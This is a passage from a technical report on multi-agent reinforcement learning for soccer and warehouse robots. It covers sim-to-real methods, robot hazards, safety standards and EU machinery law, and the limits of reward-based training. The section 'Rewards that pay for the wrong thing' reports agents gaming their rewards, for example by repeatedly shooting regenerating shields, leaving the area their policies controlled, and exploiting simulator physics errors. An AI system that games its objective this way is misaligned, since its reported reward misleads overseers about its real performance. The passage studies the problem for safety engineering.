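One remedy is to vary the simulated physics so that no single set of conditions is worth memorising. For each training episode, Haarnoja and colleagues picked new values within these ranges:

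| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Error in joint angles | up to 2.9° either way |
| Extra mass on the torso | up to 0.5 kg |
| Tilt of the motion sensor | up to 2° |
| Delay in observations | 10 to 50 milliseconds |

They also gave the simulated robot a random push every one to three seconds. Policies trained without these variations and pushes fell over every step or two on the real robot and could not score.

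Randomisation covers only the differences that engineers include. Haarnoja and colleagues deliberately varied few quantities, since too much variation can make a policy overcautious. They modelled the motors as ideal, but the real robots were so sensitive to battery charge that they could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. Hip joints also loosened, so performance fell quickly without regular maintenance. A robot that passes a test with a full battery may therefore behave differently later the same day.

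Another remedy is to estimate what the robot cannot measure. A walking robot cannot directly measure how slippery the floor is, but its recent movements contain clues, such as a foot that travels further than expected. Su and colleagues trained another network to estimate friction, motor stiffness and the ball's velocity from recent observations, and gave these estimates to the skill policies. The estimates can be checked against true values during training in the simulator but not on a real pitch, where they can be wrong if a floor or motor behaves unlike any in the simulation.

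Sensing also causes errors. Motion capture gives accurate positions, but it works only where cameras are installed, and the walls of Haarnoja and colleagues' pitch sometimes hid the ball's markers. A camera on the robot's head can go anywhere, but it has a narrow view, and motion blur and changes in light degrade its images. Tirumala and colleagues tried to prepare for this by building four realistic 3D models of their laboratory from photographs, with different lighting and furniture, and training their agents in all of them. The real robots still scored at less than half the simulated rate.

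Su and colleagues' LiDAR covers all directions and works in poor light. To make it practical, they used a highly reflective ball and mapped the surroundings beforehand. They expect robots to block each other's view of the ball more often as teams grow, and suggest simulating these blocked views in training.

### Hand-written strategy at RoboCup 2024

Full RoboCup matches are much longer and more crowded than these experiments. In the Standard Platform League, every team uses the same humanoid robot, the NAO, so teams compete mainly on software. Games last 20 minutes, all sensing and control must run on the robots, and the rules limit radio messages.

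In *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the system their team, WisTex United, used to win the league's Challenge Shield division in 2024. The team won seven of eight games and outscored its opponents 39–7. Challenge Shield teams have five robots. The league's other division, the Champions Cup, has seven robots a side and is generally more competitive.

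The team built on software that B-Human, the 2023 Champions Cup winner, had published. This supplied the walking, kicking, vision and localisation. Reinforcement learning produced four policies on top of it, and hand-written rules chose among them:

| Learned policy | What it controls | When the rules select it |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Walking and turning, or standing | An upright teammate is closer to the ball |
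| Near-goal | Walking and turning | The robot is near the ball in the opponent's goal box |
| Ball duel | Walking and turning | An opponent is within half a metre of the ball |
| Mid-field | Direction of a ready-made walk-and-kick skill | In all other cases |

The goalkeeper's behaviour was also hand-written. The mid-field, near-goal and ball-duel policies all trained without opponents. The first two trained with one robot, and the ball-duel policy with two teammates. Labiosa and colleagues name multi-agent training as future work. Their result is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can work in a multi-robot competition, but only weak evidence that MARL can.

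The team could change the hand-written rules between games, which was a practical advantage. After the near-goal policy did well, it had the robots use that policy over a larger area. The team beat one opponent 2–1 in their first game and 8–0 in their last, and credits such adjustments for the improvement. A learned team policy would normally need more training and testing before a similar change. One weakness of the rules was that each robot worked out its role separately, and roles could switch back and forth quickly.

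Su and colleagues' approach can find passes and blocking moves that nobody specified, but they have tested it with at most two robots per side. The two systems use different robots and have never played each other, so their results do not show which strategy is better.

| | Su and colleagues | Labiosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Two against one | Five against five |
| Walking and kicking | Learned | From existing software |
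| Choice among skills | Learned, with hand-written checks | Hand-written |
| Locating the ball and robots | Conventional software | Conventional software |
| Evidence from real games | Selected matches | Seven wins in eight competition games |

Labiosa and colleagues also tested how much the simulator matters. They trained the near-goal policy once in a simple simulator, where robots are moving rectangles, and once in a detailed one with realistic physics. They then counted goals by real robots and in simulation:

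| Opponents | Training simulator | Goals, real robots | Goals, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Simple | 7 of 10 | 77 of 100 |
| Goalkeeper | Detailed | 9 of 10 | 62 of 100 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | Simple | 4 of 10 | 62 of 100 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | Detailed | 9 of 10 | 60 of 100 |

The policy from the simple simulator scored at least as often in simulation, but less often on real robots. Each row covers only ten real attempts, though the gap with a defender present is large. Selecting the policy by simulation score would have meant using the worse one in the competition.

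### Newer systems in simulation

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments*, Taourirte and Mia (2025) simulated matches between larger teams, with four NAO robots on each side. Their PPO system averaged 4.32 goals per match. Adding a higher-level policy, which periodically chose a direction of movement for each robot, raised the average to 5.26.

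A third version reached 5.93 goals with a mean-field approximation, in which each robot considers the average action of its neighbours instead of each neighbour's action separately. The average stays the same size as robots are added, which avoids the exponential growth in the number of joint actions. The method is designed for large groups, but this test used only four robots.

These robots send their observations to a central server, which chooses all their actions. This system could not enter the Standard Platform League as it is, because the league requires control to run on the robots. The reward formula is $1/(-\log x)$, where $x$ is the sum of terms for scoring, closeness to the ball and control. A goal adds 1 to $x$ and the other terms are positive, so the reward for scoring is negative. This may be a misprint, but it makes the experiment harder to reproduce.

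Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots*, returned to one-against-one matches with a small two-legged robot that has ten joints. A fixed oscillator generates the rhythm of walking, and a learned policy adds corrections. The target angle for joint $i$ is

$$\theta_i = d_0^i + d_h^i\, u_f + k_i\, a_i$$

where $d_0^i$ is the joint's resting angle, $d_h^i u_f$ its swing in the walking rhythm, and $k_i a_i$ the learned correction. The policy therefore does not have to discover walking from nothing, which is the problem that left Haarnoja and colleagues' untaught robots rolling on the ground.

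Haarnoja and colleagues merged getting up and playing into one network, but Zhang and colleagues kept two networks and used a rule to switch between them. The recovery network takes over when the robot's body tilts by more than 25 degrees or drops below a set height for three consecutive checks (30 milliseconds). This network learned with the help of an upward force, which the simulator gradually removed. In 24 simulated falls, the robot took 0.715 seconds on average to stand up again. Zhang and colleagues had not yet run the policies on a physical robot, and they left cameras and teamwork to future work.

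## Hazards and safety rules for robots that share space with people

A person played alongside the robots in one of Su and colleagues' soccer games, and two of the warehouse projects assume that people work in the same aisles as the machines. Engineers were making machines safe around people long before machine learning. They usually set strict requirements for a few simple parts, such as the brakes and the sensor that triggers them, and looser ones for the software that decides where a robot goes.

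### What can go wrong

| Hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| Collision | A robot drives into a picker standing in an aisle |
| Crushing | A slow robot pins someone against a rack |
| Dropped load | A robot brakes hard and a container slides off |
| Fire | Two robots collide and damage a battery |
| Fleet-wide deadlock | Robots block each other, and people walk in to clear them |
| Fall | A legged robot loses its balance next to a person |

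None of these hazards arises in strategy games unless someone applies the same methods to physical machines or military systems.

In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London. The collision, which did not involve a person in a robot's path, started a fire. Ocado did not attribute the collision to a learned policy, so the accident is evidence about dense robot fleets in general rather than about MARL.

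In 2023, Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reported 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017, most involving stationary robots. Mobile fleets were rare for much of that period, so the figure cannot show how dangerous they are. It also cannot be used to estimate the risk from learned policies.

### How engineers make a machine safe

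Safety work starts with a hazard analysis, in which the manufacturer lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to first remove or reduce hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and finally inform users of any risk that is left. For example, if a robot could crush a picker against a rack, a wider aisle comes first, then a sensor, then a warning sign.

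A safety function is a protective measure whose failure could increase the risk. Stopping for a person in the path is one example, and it involves a laser scanner, a controller and the brakes. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for such functions, grades their reliability in five performance levels. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function will fail dangerously in an hour of operation. The last column shows minimum levels for driverless trucks, as summarised by the chip maker Texas Instruments:

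| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Functions on a driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | Warning system |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Load handling, automatic charging |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | Stability |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Braking, emergency stop, detecting people (c in some cases) |
| e | below $10^{-7}$ | None of those above |

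If no product standard sets the required performance level, engineers can derive it by estimating how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 expressly covers both mobile and stationary machinery.

The failure probabilities add up along the chain from sensor to brake. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Siemens emergency stop. Its button and wiring contribute about $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, the controller $5.0 \times 10^{-9}$, and the two switches that cut the power $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$. The total is $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$, well within level e. The level also depends on the system's architecture, on how many dangerous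 faults it detects by itself, and on how well it resists a single cause that disables both channels.

A mobile robot's person detection is usually less reliable than this. Omron's manual for its LD robots gives $6.33 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour for laser detection of people, which is level d. With robots running continuously, that is one failure in about 180 years for a single robot and one every 66 days for a fleet of 1,000. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way before anyone notices the fault, but the rate for a fleet may still be too high to ignore.

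These figures mainly measure hardware failures. A processor's hourly failure rate doesn't cover cases where every component works but the neural network chooses the wrong action. This can happen, for instance, when a person is kneeling and the training data contained only people standing.

The last step is verification, which combines calculations with tests on the real machine. Passing a test does not establish a performance level. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, a 2026 report on robot trials in public settings, describes a cleaning robot that stopped at the edge of a staircase in a pedestrian underpass in Ulm, Germany. The testers also checked its certified laser scanner but did not calculate the reliability of its safety functions. In another trial, a park-cleaning robot's visual detection missed the leg of a charcoal grill. Operating mode also affected the results. One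 robot had a target speed of 0.3 m/s when driving itself but went faster under remote control, and its impact force then exceeded the acceptable limit.

### One protective stop in numbers

A protective stop is a safety-related stop that a protective device, such as a scanner, triggers automatically. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at $v = 2$ m/s, takes $t = 0.2$ s to detect a person and apply its brakes, and then slows at $b = 2$ m/s². Its stopping distance is

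$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 \text{ m}$$

By coincidence, 1.4 m is also the maximum stopping distance, including reaction, of an orchard robot in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025). Its laser sensor should detect the reflective strips on a high-visibility vest from about 3.6 m. This leaves a margin of about 2.2 m if the person is wearing the vest and standing still.

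Changing one value at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |
| Speed of 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| Speed of 3 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.25 m | 2.85 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Braking at 1 m/s² (heavy load or slippery floor) | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down helps more than reacting faster.

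The 1.4 m is enough only if the person stands still. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop. In that time, someone walking toward it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed assumed in the safety standard ISO 13855, would cover another 1.9 m, so the two would have to be at least 3.3 m apart when the robot detects the person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes further allowances, including one for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection and one for errors in the robot's measured position.

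Stopping in time is harder at blind corners. If someone steps out from behind a rack 1 m ahead, the robot travels 0.4 m before it starts braking and has 0.6 m left in which to stop. It hits the person at about 1.3 m/s, with 40% of its original kinetic energy. To stop within 1 m, it would have to approach the corner at no more than about 1.6 m/s. The stop therefore works only if another part of the system limits the robot's speed where visibility is poor.

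### Standards for mobile robots

ISO 3691-4, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the standard that most closely fits the warehouse fleets. According to ISO (2023), it applies to driverless industrial trucks, including automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. It does not cover the additional hazards of military use or of trucks intended for public zones.

According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, the brakes must engage if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. They must also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. For the robot in the example, that means a detection range of at least 1.4 m, or 2.4 m if a heavy load halves its braking. The truck must stop automatically if it exceeds its rated speed. The load must stay in place during a protective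 stop, because otherwise a container could fall on someone.

TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) describes the standard's previous edition, which listed 27 safety functions. That edition required a truck to stop before its rigid parts touched a stationary person. According to TÜV Rheinland, it did not cover people who approach a truck or step sideways into its path. The blind-corner collision could therefore happen even with a truck that fully met the stopping requirement.

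That edition based speed limits on the space around the truck. With more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead, a truck could travel at its rated speed if person detection was active. If detection was muted, the limit was 0.3 m/s, and the area needed floor markings or extra warnings. At 0.3 m/s, the robot in the example would travel about 8 cm after its bumper touched someone.

ANSI/A3 R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, also covers robots that work together as a fleet. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself. According to ANSI, Part 3, published in 2026, sets out users' responsibilities for safe operation in their own workplace. This division of duties matters for MARL because the same robot can be safe in one layout and dangerous in another.

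ISO 10218 covers industrial robots such as mechanical arms. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025) because the hazards also depend on the tool and the workplace. Part 1 does not apply where the public has access. ISO 10218 and a related technical specification describe two ways to let people work close to a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person approaches, and power and force limiting keeps any contact below injury thresholds.

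| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | Current |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots | Part 1 from 2020, reaffirmed in 2026; Part 3 new in 2026 |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | Current |
| ISO 13849-1:2023 | Reliability of safety functions | Current |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery sold or put into service in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
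| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | In development |

### European law on learned behaviour

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and is legally binding. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. A risk assessment may require both. The machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, or for temporary use in laboratory research.

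For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour changes in foreseeable ways. The control system must not let such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions, which must be available for a year. More generally, neither operators nor the machine itself may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase.

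The assessment must also cover risks from the interaction of machines that function as an integral whole. A centrally coordinated warehouse fleet appears to fit that description, so testing one robot by itself would not be enough.

Stricter treatment applies if a self-evolving component performs a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that such components need a conformity assessment by a third party. But the Regulation never defines "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the term could mean only systems that keep learning after delivery, or could also include models that learned beforehand and no longer change. Nearly all the policies in the warehouse and soccer projects are of the second kind. On a plain reading, the law treats the main cases as follows:

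| Use of learning | Compulsory third-party assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
|---|---|
| Route planner, trained and then fixed, with an independent stop | No, because the planner performs no safety function |
| Route planner that keeps learning at work, with an independent stop | No, but the manufacturer must assess how it could change |
| Person detector that keeps learning and triggers the stop | Yes |
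| Person detector, trained and then fixed, that triggers the stop | Unclear |

Manufacturers therefore have both a legal and a technical reason to keep learning out of safety functions. The planner must still meet the general requirement that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations.

On 27 July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and took machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace-safety policy. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that lawmakers removed binding rules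 for AI systems on which workers' lives may depend. Until the Commission acts, the specific obligations for learned safety components are less certain than they would have been under the AI Act, although the Machinery Regulation's own requirements apply from January 2027.

### A learned planner with an independent stop

The usual defence of learned control in a warehouse is that the policy only suggests where to go, as in Krnjaic and colleagues' system. A separate safety system monitors the space ahead and applies the brakes if a person is too close, whatever the policy has chosen. Retraining the policy does not change how the scanner, safety controller and brakes work.

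This argument is sound for the hazard that the stop covers. If the sensor can detect a person standing in the path, the robot is within its speed limit, and the brakes work, the robot will not drive into that person even if its policy chooses actions at random. Engineers can verify this without understanding the neural network.

However, the safety system must be independent in practice. Suppose a warehouse allows robots to mute their person detection in certain loading areas, and the planner's software signals when a robot has entered one. An error in the planner could then switch off the protection. The same problem arises if the planner sets the speed limit at a blind corner. The location and speed signals that control the protection must come from parts as reliable as the stop itself.

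The planner also affects how often people depend on the stop. Suppose a new policy finds a shorter route through an aisle where people pack orders, and each robot now has to stop for someone 20 times a day instead of once. The stop is as reliable as before, but a fault in it is much more likely to occur when a person is in the way. Frequency of exposure is one of the three estimates used to set the required performance level, so new routes can undermine the original analysis even if the safety hardware stays the same.

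Robots can also endanger each other in ways that a stop designed for people does not prevent. A robot moving at 2 m/s that stops in 1.4 m can avoid a stationary person with a detection range of 2 m. Two such robots driving toward each other need 2.8 m between them to stop. The gap is only 1.2 m by the time both begin to brake, so they collide while each is still moving at about 1.3 m/s. Only the planner or a longer detection range can prevent this. The Erith fire shows that a collision between robots can endanger a building even when nobody is in their path.

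Deadlock is another problem that braking cannot solve. When the two robots in the narrow aisle both stop, each is behaving safely but neither can proceed. Li and colleagues' warehouse planner uses a standstill as its safe fallback, which is reasonable for one missed planning step. If a whole fleet stays stuck, staff may have to walk among the robots to free them, and the robots may block an exit. Preventing this requires limits on the robots' joint behaviour, such as one-way aisles or a cap on the number of robots in an area.

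### Robots that cannot simply switch off

A wheeled robot can end a stop with its power off and its brakes engaged, and it then stays in place without any computation. A walking robot, however, falls over when it loses power.

The danger of a fall depends on the robot's size. If the centre of mass of Haarnoja and colleagues' soccer robot is at about half its 51 cm height, a fall releases roughly 9 joules. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor would release about 530 joules, some 60 times as much. Falls are an expected part of play for small soccer robots, but a fall by the larger robot would be a serious hazard to a worker beside it.

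Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, call this the fail-passive gap. They built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain along the open side. When a person interrupts the light beams, a safety controller sends a wireless message that tells the robot to stop walking and stand still. The response time has six parts:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
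| Safety input registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 ms |

The largest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, the total that Ding and colleagues give, but this assumes the usual wireless delay. If the wireless message takes as long as the system allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover about 2 m. The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 m, so the delay greatly affects where the curtain can go.

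Established methods can rate the system up to the point where the stop message leaves the controller. The largest part of the delay comes after that and depends on the robot's own balancing software, which has no known failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system meets a performance level. In 12 tests, they cut the communication link in four ways, and the robot came to a balanced stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but 12 tests are too few to support a claim about failures per million hours.

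An abrupt halt can tip a walking robot too far for it to recover its balance, so a harder stop is not always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. The safety distance therefore has to allow for the phase of the walk from which stopping takes longest. Even after the robot has stopped, a software fault or a failed sensor can make it fall.

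In its study of standards for humanoid robots, IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, identified stability as the critical bottleneck. ISO proposed a new standard, explaining that among the existing ones, ISO 3691-4 excludes actively balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in 2028. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public,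 so it would not cover a soccer match between legged robots and members of the public. A separate part will deal with integrating the robots into a particular site.

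## Why reward-driven training does not secure safety

A safety requirement sets a limit, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, in which a collision is one penalty among others. A policy can therefore achieve a very high reward and still exceed the limit.

### A penalty is a price

A robot stands at a crossing, one move short of its goal. Arriving pays 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting one step reduces this to 0.95, so going first saves 0.05. Going first also carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a collision, for which the designer subtracts a penalty $C$. Going first still has the higher expected reward if

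$$0.05 > \frac{C}{10{,}000}, \qquad \text{that is, if } C < 500$$

With a penalty of 100, a perfectly trained robot goes first every time and collides about once in 10,000 crossings. Only a penalty above 500 deters it, and the rarer the collision, the larger the penalty has to be:

| Collision risk when going first | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | above 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | above 500 |
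| 1 in 1,000,000 | above 50,000 |

The designer has to know the risk to set the penalty, but the risk depends on a policy that has not been trained yet. The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. With a penalty of 600, the robot waits. If the operator later doubles the reward for arriving to speed up deliveries, going first saves 0.10 and the threshold rises to 1,000. After retraining, the robot goes first, although nobody changed the safety term.

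Published reward functions trade safety against task success in this way. In the one-against-one soccer matches of Haarnoja and colleagues, a robot earned 1,000 for a goal and, when within a metre of its opponent, lost up to 1 per decision for moving toward it. At 40 decisions a second, and ignoring discounting, a robot would have to run straight at its opponent for 25 seconds to lose as much reward as one goal earns.

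Rare collisions are also hard to learn from, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 600, going first loses 0.01 per crossing on average. But a training batch with 2,000 such crossings has an 82% chance of containing no collision, and going first then looks better by 0.05 per crossing. In a batch with one collision, the penalty of 600 outweighs the 100 gained from the time saved. Successive updates can therefore push the policy in opposite directions.

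### Why a very large penalty can stop the robots

A very large collision penalty can teach a robot to stand still. Suppose that early in training the robot collides on 1 trip in 20, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 600 for colliding. The average reward per trip is $1 - 600/20 = -29$, while the reward for standing still is 0. Moving earns a higher reward only once the robot collides on fewer than 1 trip in 600, but a robot that has learned to stand still gets no practice at avoiding collisions.

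Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, found both effects with a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They trained it for 15,000 attempts at each of four penalties:

| Penalty for a collision | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 | The arm never learned to avoid the obstacle |
| 100 | Reward similar to that with a penalty of 200 |
| 200 | Half as many collisions as with a penalty of 100 |
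| 1,000 | The arm stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets |

The arm received a reward of 2 for each time step it spent close to the target, so ten steps there (a tenth of a second) offset a penalty of 20.

Teams of agents show the same pattern. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, tested fixed penalties in eight simulated tasks. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the agents generally did the task well but often broke the safety limits, while a weight of 0.5 made them much safer but they did the task badly. In one task, three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. At the lower weight they left one agent behind, and at the higher weight they abandoned the goals altogether. How well a given weight worked also varied widely between tasks.

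*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) describes a simulation of 50 pedestrians at the crossing of two corridors, all controlled by copies of one network. With a collision penalty of 20, most of them stood still. This crowd used the least energy of any tested, so it scored best on the paper's main measure of efficiency. Standing still was penalized less than walking because the time limit was short and the penalty for not arriving was mild. With other design choices, one group often crossed efficiently while the other never moved, and the success rate stayed at 50%.

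Designers can respond by penalizing inactivity. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) adds a constant "living penalty" to the reward of a policy that steers a vessel, because the vessel could otherwise get a reward of zero by staying in a safe spot. This discourages freezing but also penalizes every justified wait. If the penalty is 0.01 per step and the reward for arriving is 1, a warehouse robot that waits 100 steps for a person to finish loading loses as much as it gains by arriving.

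A penalty for each step can also reward crashing. If a collision ends the episode with 100 steps left, the robot avoids 100 step penalties of 0.01 each, so any collision penalty below 1 leaves it with more total reward. An incentive like this may explain an early result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trained a simulated robot arm to reach past pillars. When collisions ended the episode, the policy without an additional safety term reached a 100% collision rate in training. The researchers then let episodes continue after a collision.

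### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

The rest of the reward can also encourage unwanted behaviour. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the standard reward, before scaling, is one point for each point of damage dealt, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle. Some enemy units have shields that regrow. If a shield absorbs 50 points, agents can shoot it down, let it recover and shoot again, and four rounds of this earn as much as the bonus for winning.

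Agents did learn this trick, as Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, recounts in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of first-hand reports by Dharna, Lu and colleagues. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how it looks during training, in a battle where three long-range units face five close-range ones. The agents soon won almost every time. Later their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, so anyone watching only the reward would have concluded that they were improving.

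In other early experiments with the benchmark, the reward also rose as expected. The researchers discovered only by looking at the games that the agents had learned to leave the area where the learned policies controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in program then took over the units and fought quite well. Dharna and colleagues also describe simulated hide-and-seek, in which agents exploited errors in the simulated physics to push ramps through the walls and ride around on boxes. A robot that learned to depend on such errors would fail in a real building.

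Robot soccer has similar problems with rewards. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) capped the reward for ball speed so that the robot could not keep earning more by kicking too hard. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a robot learning to dribble from its own sensor data earned a bonus of 10 whenever its estimate of the ball's position crossed the goal line. That estimate was sometimes wrong, so the robot could earn the bonus without scoring. The paper counted real goals separately.

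A reward can also omit a hazard. The published order-picking reward penalizes a vehicle 0.01 for each time step but doesn't penalize it for entering a crowded aisle, so the vehicle receives 0.01 more reward if it saves one step by choosing a shelf that takes it among people.

Most of these faults are easy to correct once someone notices them. But Dharna and colleagues advise designers not to trust a new objective even after extensive experiments. A fault that would only waste some training time in a game may go unnoticed in a warehouse until it causes an accident.

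### Sensible robots that are unsafe together

Even a correct reward for each robot does not guarantee that the robots will be safe together. Two robots meet at a crossing, and each has to decide at the same moment whether to go or wait. The rewards, with robot 1's first, are:

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

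If robot 2 goes with probability $q$, robot 1 earns on average

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-10) = 1 - 11q$$

by going, and 0 by waiting. If $q$ is below 1/11, robot 1 does better to go, and if $q$ is above 1/11, it does better to wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both robots use the same probabilities and neither can gain by changing, each therefore goes with probability 1/11. They collide in 1 of every 121 encounters. Each earns 0 on average, no more than if both always waited.

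A more cautious policy would be better for both robots. If both go with probability $q$, each earns an average of $q(1-q) - 10q^2 = q - 11q^2$, which is highest at $q = 1/22$. Training on individual rewards does not settle at this value, because a robot whose partner goes only 1 time in 22 earns 0.5 on average by going. Training on the sum of both rewards removes this incentive and makes 1/22 the equilibrium. The robots still collide in 1 of 484 encounters, because neither knows what the other will do.

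A right-of-way rule, such as giving priority to the robot on the right, removes the collisions:

| Arrangement | Collisions | Average reward per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 1 in 121 | 0 |
| Best shared policy, choosing independently | 1 in 484 | 0.02 |
| Right-of-way rule | none | 0.5 |

The rule works only if both robots detect each other and agree on which has priority.

A higher penalty makes collisions rarer without solving the coordination problem. With a penalty of 1,000, each robot goes with probability 1/1,001 in the symmetric equilibrium, and they collide about once in a million encounters. But one of them gets through in only about 1 encounter in 500.

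Parameter sharing makes this situation more likely, because robots with identical policies and mirror-image views cannot adopt different roles. An identity number or a priority signal would let them learn a right-of-way rule, but training does not guarantee that they will.

Robots with separate networks can learn different roles. If one learns always to go and the other always to wait, they never collide and neither gains by changing. But this holds only for that pair. If half of a large fleet has learned to go and half to wait, both robots will go in about a quarter of random encounters, even though each robot's policy worked with its training partner.

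Non-stationarity causes the same mismatch during training, and a software update that reaches only some of the robots can cause it again after deployment. Wang, Damani and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* that individual rewards can produce selfish behaviour in path planning, where each robot is rewarded for reaching its own goal but the operator cares about how many robots arrive.

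### Learning from mistakes requires mistakes

The robots at the first crossing have to collide to learn from reward alone that going first is too dangerous. Even ten collisions, a small sample, would take about 100,000 attempts. Pham and colleagues concluded from their experiment that, unless safety constraints are explicit, it is difficult to learn a safe policy without violating them many times.

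Many learning methods also make agents take some actions at random to find out whether better ones exist. A robot that makes five decisions a second and chooses 1% of them at random takes about 180 random actions an hour. In a fleet of 100 such robots, at least one acts at random in about 63% of time steps, so the others have to learn while their neighbours behave erratically.

This exploration can be dangerous and still miss the joint actions that matter most. Two particular robots both act at random in only 1 time step in 10,000, and they may hardly ever do so while facing each other at a blind corner. Training can finish without the robots ever trying the combination of actions that causes an accident.

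Some randomness may also remain after training, depending on how the operator turns the policy's probabilities into actions. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* describes drawbacks to both usual options. Agents that always take the average action can get stuck against an obstacle or each other, while agents that choose actions randomly from the learned probabilities make small erratic movements, which can lead to unpredictable mistakes.

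### Rare failures in a large fleet

As with faults in person detection, a failure rate that sounds low for one robot adds up across a fleet. If a policy fails dangerously once in a million robot-hours, a single robot that works 20 hours a day, or 7,300 hours a year, would fail about once in 137 years. For a fleet of 1,000 robots, the expected number of failures per year is

$$1{,}000 \times 20 \times 365 \times 10^{-6} = 7.3$$

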